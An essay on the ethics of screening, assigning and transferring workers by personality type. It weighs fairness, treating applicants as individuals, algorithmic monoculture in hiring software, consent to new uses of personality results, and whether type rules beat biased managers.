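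People have some control over their personalities, since genes account for only about 40 to 50 percent of personality differences. An introvert can also act like an extravert, or answer a questionnaire like one. Defenders reply that a woman who could pass as a man would still have a complaint if she had to do so. They extend the Fairness Principle to cover features that people could change only by going against a core part of who they are.

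The harder problem is that the principle seems to forbid too much. Nobody chooses to have a good singing voice or a talent for numbers, yet choirs and accounting firms hire for them. Defenders of the principle accept that relevance to the job sometimes outweighs fairness, as when an airline needs pilots who can reach the controls. The question is then how relevant a trait must be, and a gap of 54 to 46 matters far less than being unable to reach the controls.

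If a museum needs a guide to talk to strangers for seven hours a day, sociability is plainly relevant. The Relevance Principle then gives no reason against choosing a sociable guide, and any unfairness to shy applicants is probably outweighed. Because a guide's job consists of talking to people, this case differs from that of a firm that wants outgoing accountants. Defenders could say that visitors' taste for lively guides is an unfair social ideal, like a taste for good-looking staff, but that point is fair about the accountants, not the guide.

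A museum hiring a tour guide needs someone who can hold a group's attention, and an extravert label doesn't show that an applicant can. The museum could ask each applicant to lead a 20-minute tour. If an introvert leads it well, rejecting her for her type ignores the relevant ability, even in a job that seems to suit extraverts. A manager who worries that the work will tire her can describe the working day and let her decide.

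The comparison with race and sex also depends on why discrimination is wrong, and philosophers disagree about that. *You Are Not Worth the Risk* (Scholes, 2014) summarizes several accounts. For Deborah Hellman, discrimination is wrong when it demeans people by denying their equal moral worth. A silent filter for J types probably doesn't demean anyone in this sense. For Sophia Moreau, discrimination is wrong when certain traits count against people as they pursue important opportunities. The introvert's complaint is stronger on Moreau's account, if personality is one of those traits.

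### Judging a person by a category

The bookkeeper could make a simpler complaint, that the employer never looked at her. People often call this a failure to treat someone as an individual, an objection that *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018) describes as "disarmingly slippery". Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, quote a definition by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen: we treat people as individuals if we take account of all the relevant information about them, statistical or not, that is reasonably available. Applied to the bookkeeper, the argument is:

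- The employer has, or could easily get, evidence of how well she keeps books.
- That evidence is a better guide to her work than her P.
- The filter rejects her before anyone looks at it.
- The employer therefore fails to treat her as an individual.

A filter that selects Js over Ps without considering work samples can reject a P who is more likely to be a good bookkeeper than a J it keeps. Suppose that 61 percent of above-median bookkeepers pass a work-sample test and 39 percent of the others do, which is about what Sackett and colleagues' validity estimate implies. If the test and the personality letter make independent errors, a P who passes the test has a 57 percent chance of being an above-median bookkeeper, and a J who fails it has a 43 percent chance.

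An employer can object that all selection generalizes. A firm that hires people with engineering degrees does so too, because some people without degrees would do the work well. Scholes answers that a degree is direct evidence of what this applicant has done and can do, while living in a bad neighborhood or smoking is not, even if either correlates with productivity across a group.

A type label falls between the two. It comes from the applicant's own answers, so it is more informative about her than her address is. But it records her preferences, and inferring that she keeps accurate books because she prefers order relies on a generalization about other people. On Scholes's test, the label is closer to the address.

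Interviews reward personality too, and a charming applicant may beat a competent one. That is a good reason to distrust casual interviews, but not to add a second measure of personality. In an interview, a bookkeeper can at least describe how she caught an error in last year's accounts.

Employers also say they can't consider everyone individually. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed hiring records in which each position drew 2,404 applications on average. Nobody can read that many carefully, but software that can read a four-letter personality type can also read years of experience or mark a short test.

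The letter is easiest to defend as a tie-breaker. If a J and a P both pass the work sample, the J has a 65 percent chance of being above the median and the P 57 percent. An employer who considers the letter after everything else meets Lippert-Rasmussen's definition. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson objects that this definition requires only care with evidence. In the abstract of *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), he writes that the requirement is to show a kind of respect, based on autonomy, rather than to avoid generalizing. A manager who reasons "she's a P, so she'll miss deadlines" treats her conduct as settled, though it is up to her whether she meets them. The manager could instead ask both applicants how they keep track of deadlines.

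### One manager's whim or every employer's rule

A manager who refuses to hire anyone who wears cufflinks is being silly, but it's hard to say that he wrongs the applicants. He owes it to his firm, not to them, to choose well, and they can apply elsewhere. But if every firm buys software with the same rule, cufflink wearers can't get hired anywhere. An exclusion that broad needs a justification, and there is none if the rule doesn't even serve the employers.

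If ten firms each reject half of all applicants for unrelated bad reasons, a given applicant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being rejected by all ten, but if all ten keep only J types, every P type is certain to be rejected everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells Cathy O'Neil's account of Kyle Behm, who learned that the companies that had turned him down all used the same hiring algorithm.

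Bommasani and colleagues offer the best evidence that this happens. They studied 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 through pymetrics, a vendor whose online games measure traits such as risk-taking and altruism. Its models give each applicant a score rather than a type, and the researchers sorted the scores into "recommend" or "do not recommend". Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any of them, and among those who applied to ten, 4 percent were not. If every application had independently faced the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, the figures would be about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. After accounting for differences in rejection rates between positions, the researchers still found more people rejected from every position than chance would produce.

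Some of the overlap in rejections may reflect sound judgment. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with a study that sent invented applications to 108 large American firms, where rejections overlapped only as much as chance predicts. But those applicants were designed to be equally appealing, while real ones differ in ability, so good employers would agree about some of them. The researchers had no measure of ability or of the models' validity, so they can't say how many of the people rejected everywhere deserved a job.

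The study also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. However, an applicant would need about 25 applications, rather than ten, to be 99.9 percent sure of a recommendation.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm is as harmful as suggested by critics such as the philosopher Kathleen Creel, one of Bommasani's co-authors. If the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and nothing is known about how the firms rank them. If the firms share one ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate comes last and stays jobless in two of them. If they rank separately, there are 36 combinations, and she stays jobless in 12. Her chance of staying jobless is one in three either way.

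That is a good answer to the claim that shared software creates unemployment, but it doesn't help someone labeled P, who knows where the rule ranks her. Hedden and Raghavan also assume that a decent algorithm would respond to recent performance and new qualifications, so that the people ranked at the bottom change. But a P who has kept perfect books for ten years is still recorded as a P.

They concede that varied judgments can choose better people than a single one, because different firms make different errors. If every firm hired only J types, the 46 above-median bookkeepers in every 100 P types would be rejected everywhere, whereas firms that made different mistakes would hire some of them. Creel proposes that firms add some randomness to their screening, which would lower the quality of hires only slightly if the label predicts little. A firm that dropped its J filter for half of its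 vacancies would get about 52 above-median bookkeepers per 100 hires instead of 54.

The other defense of a single rule is that people can inspect and correct it more easily than thousands of private hunches, which is true if they have access to it. The vendor's own researchers had found no worrying racial gaps across all applications combined. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in about 11 percent of them. They could do so only because the vendor agreed to share its data, and they worry that their findings will discourage others from doing the same. Employers may not notice the errors either, since a firm that rejects every applicant labeled P never sees how well those applicants would have done the job.

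### A type given for another purpose

A worker who shares his personality type in a workshop expects colleagues to learn, for example, that he likes time to think before meetings. If staffing software later uses his type to reassign him, his agreement to share it doesn't cover that use, because he might have answered differently, or declined to answer, had he known.

Using personality results for staffing changes their consequences, and the change falls hardest on the people who answered honestly. Colleagues who guessed how the firm might use the results and answered like extraverts keep their client teams. An employer could reply that the information is the same and that nobody is worse off for its being true, but this overlooks the consequences of the new use.

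Scholes compares hiring with insurance, which also judges people by group averages. Insurance customers know this and accept it to get protection. Job applicants often don't know which of their details an employer will treat as a risk, so they can't agree to it or refuse. Applicants to pymetrics's clients face a version of this problem, because the vendor stores their game results and reuses them for any other client they apply to within 330 days. A manufacturer may therefore judge someone on games they played for a bank.

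Asking again would solve part of the problem, but a worker or applicant who is asked openly may still have no good choice. Scholes gives the example of a smoker asked about smoking on a job application. He can quit smoking, lie, tell the truth and lose the job, or refuse to answer and probably lose it too. An introvert asked about type has only the last three options. For consent to mean much, people who refuse must be no worse off than those who agree, and a filter that requires a J can't meet that condition.

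### Software against a biased manager

The best argument for a type rule is that human hiring may be worse. It is often unfair, or at least people experience it that way. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, surveyed 246 job seekers on a Danish recruitment agency's panel, and 74 reported discrimination or unfair treatment. They most often suspected their age as the reason. A rule based only on a type letter doesn't take age into account and gives a manager's friends no advantage.

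For this argument to succeed, several things must be true:

- The label predicts performance in the job concerned, and better than the manager does. Even an unstructured interview predicts better than a J, so the manager would have to be far worse than the average interviewer.
- It predicts about equally well for the groups the manager is biased against. Otherwise the rule replaces his prejudice with a test that works only for others.
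- The software actually removes his bias. If he chose the J rule because he thinks P types are sloppy, or if a model learned from his past decisions, it repeats his bias more consistently.
- No better rule is available. Software can score a work sample without knowing an applicant's age or type.

The validity estimate for interviews may overstate how well managers choose people, because a biased supervisor may later give high ratings to those a biased interviewer liked. Even so, the last condition almost never holds. There is often a good case for replacing a biased manager with software, but only if the software measures the work.

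Consistency is also worth less than it seems, because people's type letters often change on a retest. A rule that treats every J alike may therefore treat the same person differently from one month to the next.

### Hiring, team assignment and transfer

The strength of each argument depends on the decision. In hiring, the complaint about scale is strongest, because the bookkeeper may meet the same filter at many firms. The complaint about changed purpose is weak if the form openly asks for her type, although her options are still poor. The employer has less evidence about her than about its own staff, but it can get more with a short test.

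Team assignment is the easiest use of personality types to defend. If mixing introverts and extraverts improved projects slightly, and a firm rotated its teams every few months, nobody would lose a job and careers would suffer little. A manager could explain to an INFP worker why she wanted him on another team and listen to his answer. If he had agreed to this use of his type, there would be little to object to. But if the program always gave introverts the work that clients never see, the assignments would together be closer to a demotion.

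Involuntary transfers are the hardest use of personality types to justify. Suppose software moves an analyst from client work to a back office because he was typed as an introvert at a workshop, despite five years of good client reviews. With an applicant, the firm might say it had little other evidence, but it already has this analyst's reviews. He can't easily move to another team, because every team in the company uses the same software, and leaving the company would mean losing his seniority.

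The transfer may also make the prediction come true. Scholes describes a company in West Africa whose British managers promoted African staff but expected them to do badly. The managers took responsibilities away from the new posts, which left the staff little chance to show what they could do. After two years in the back office, the analyst will have fewer clients who know him and less practice at meetings than an extravert with the same start. A model trained on the firm's records would then predict that introverts do less well with clients.
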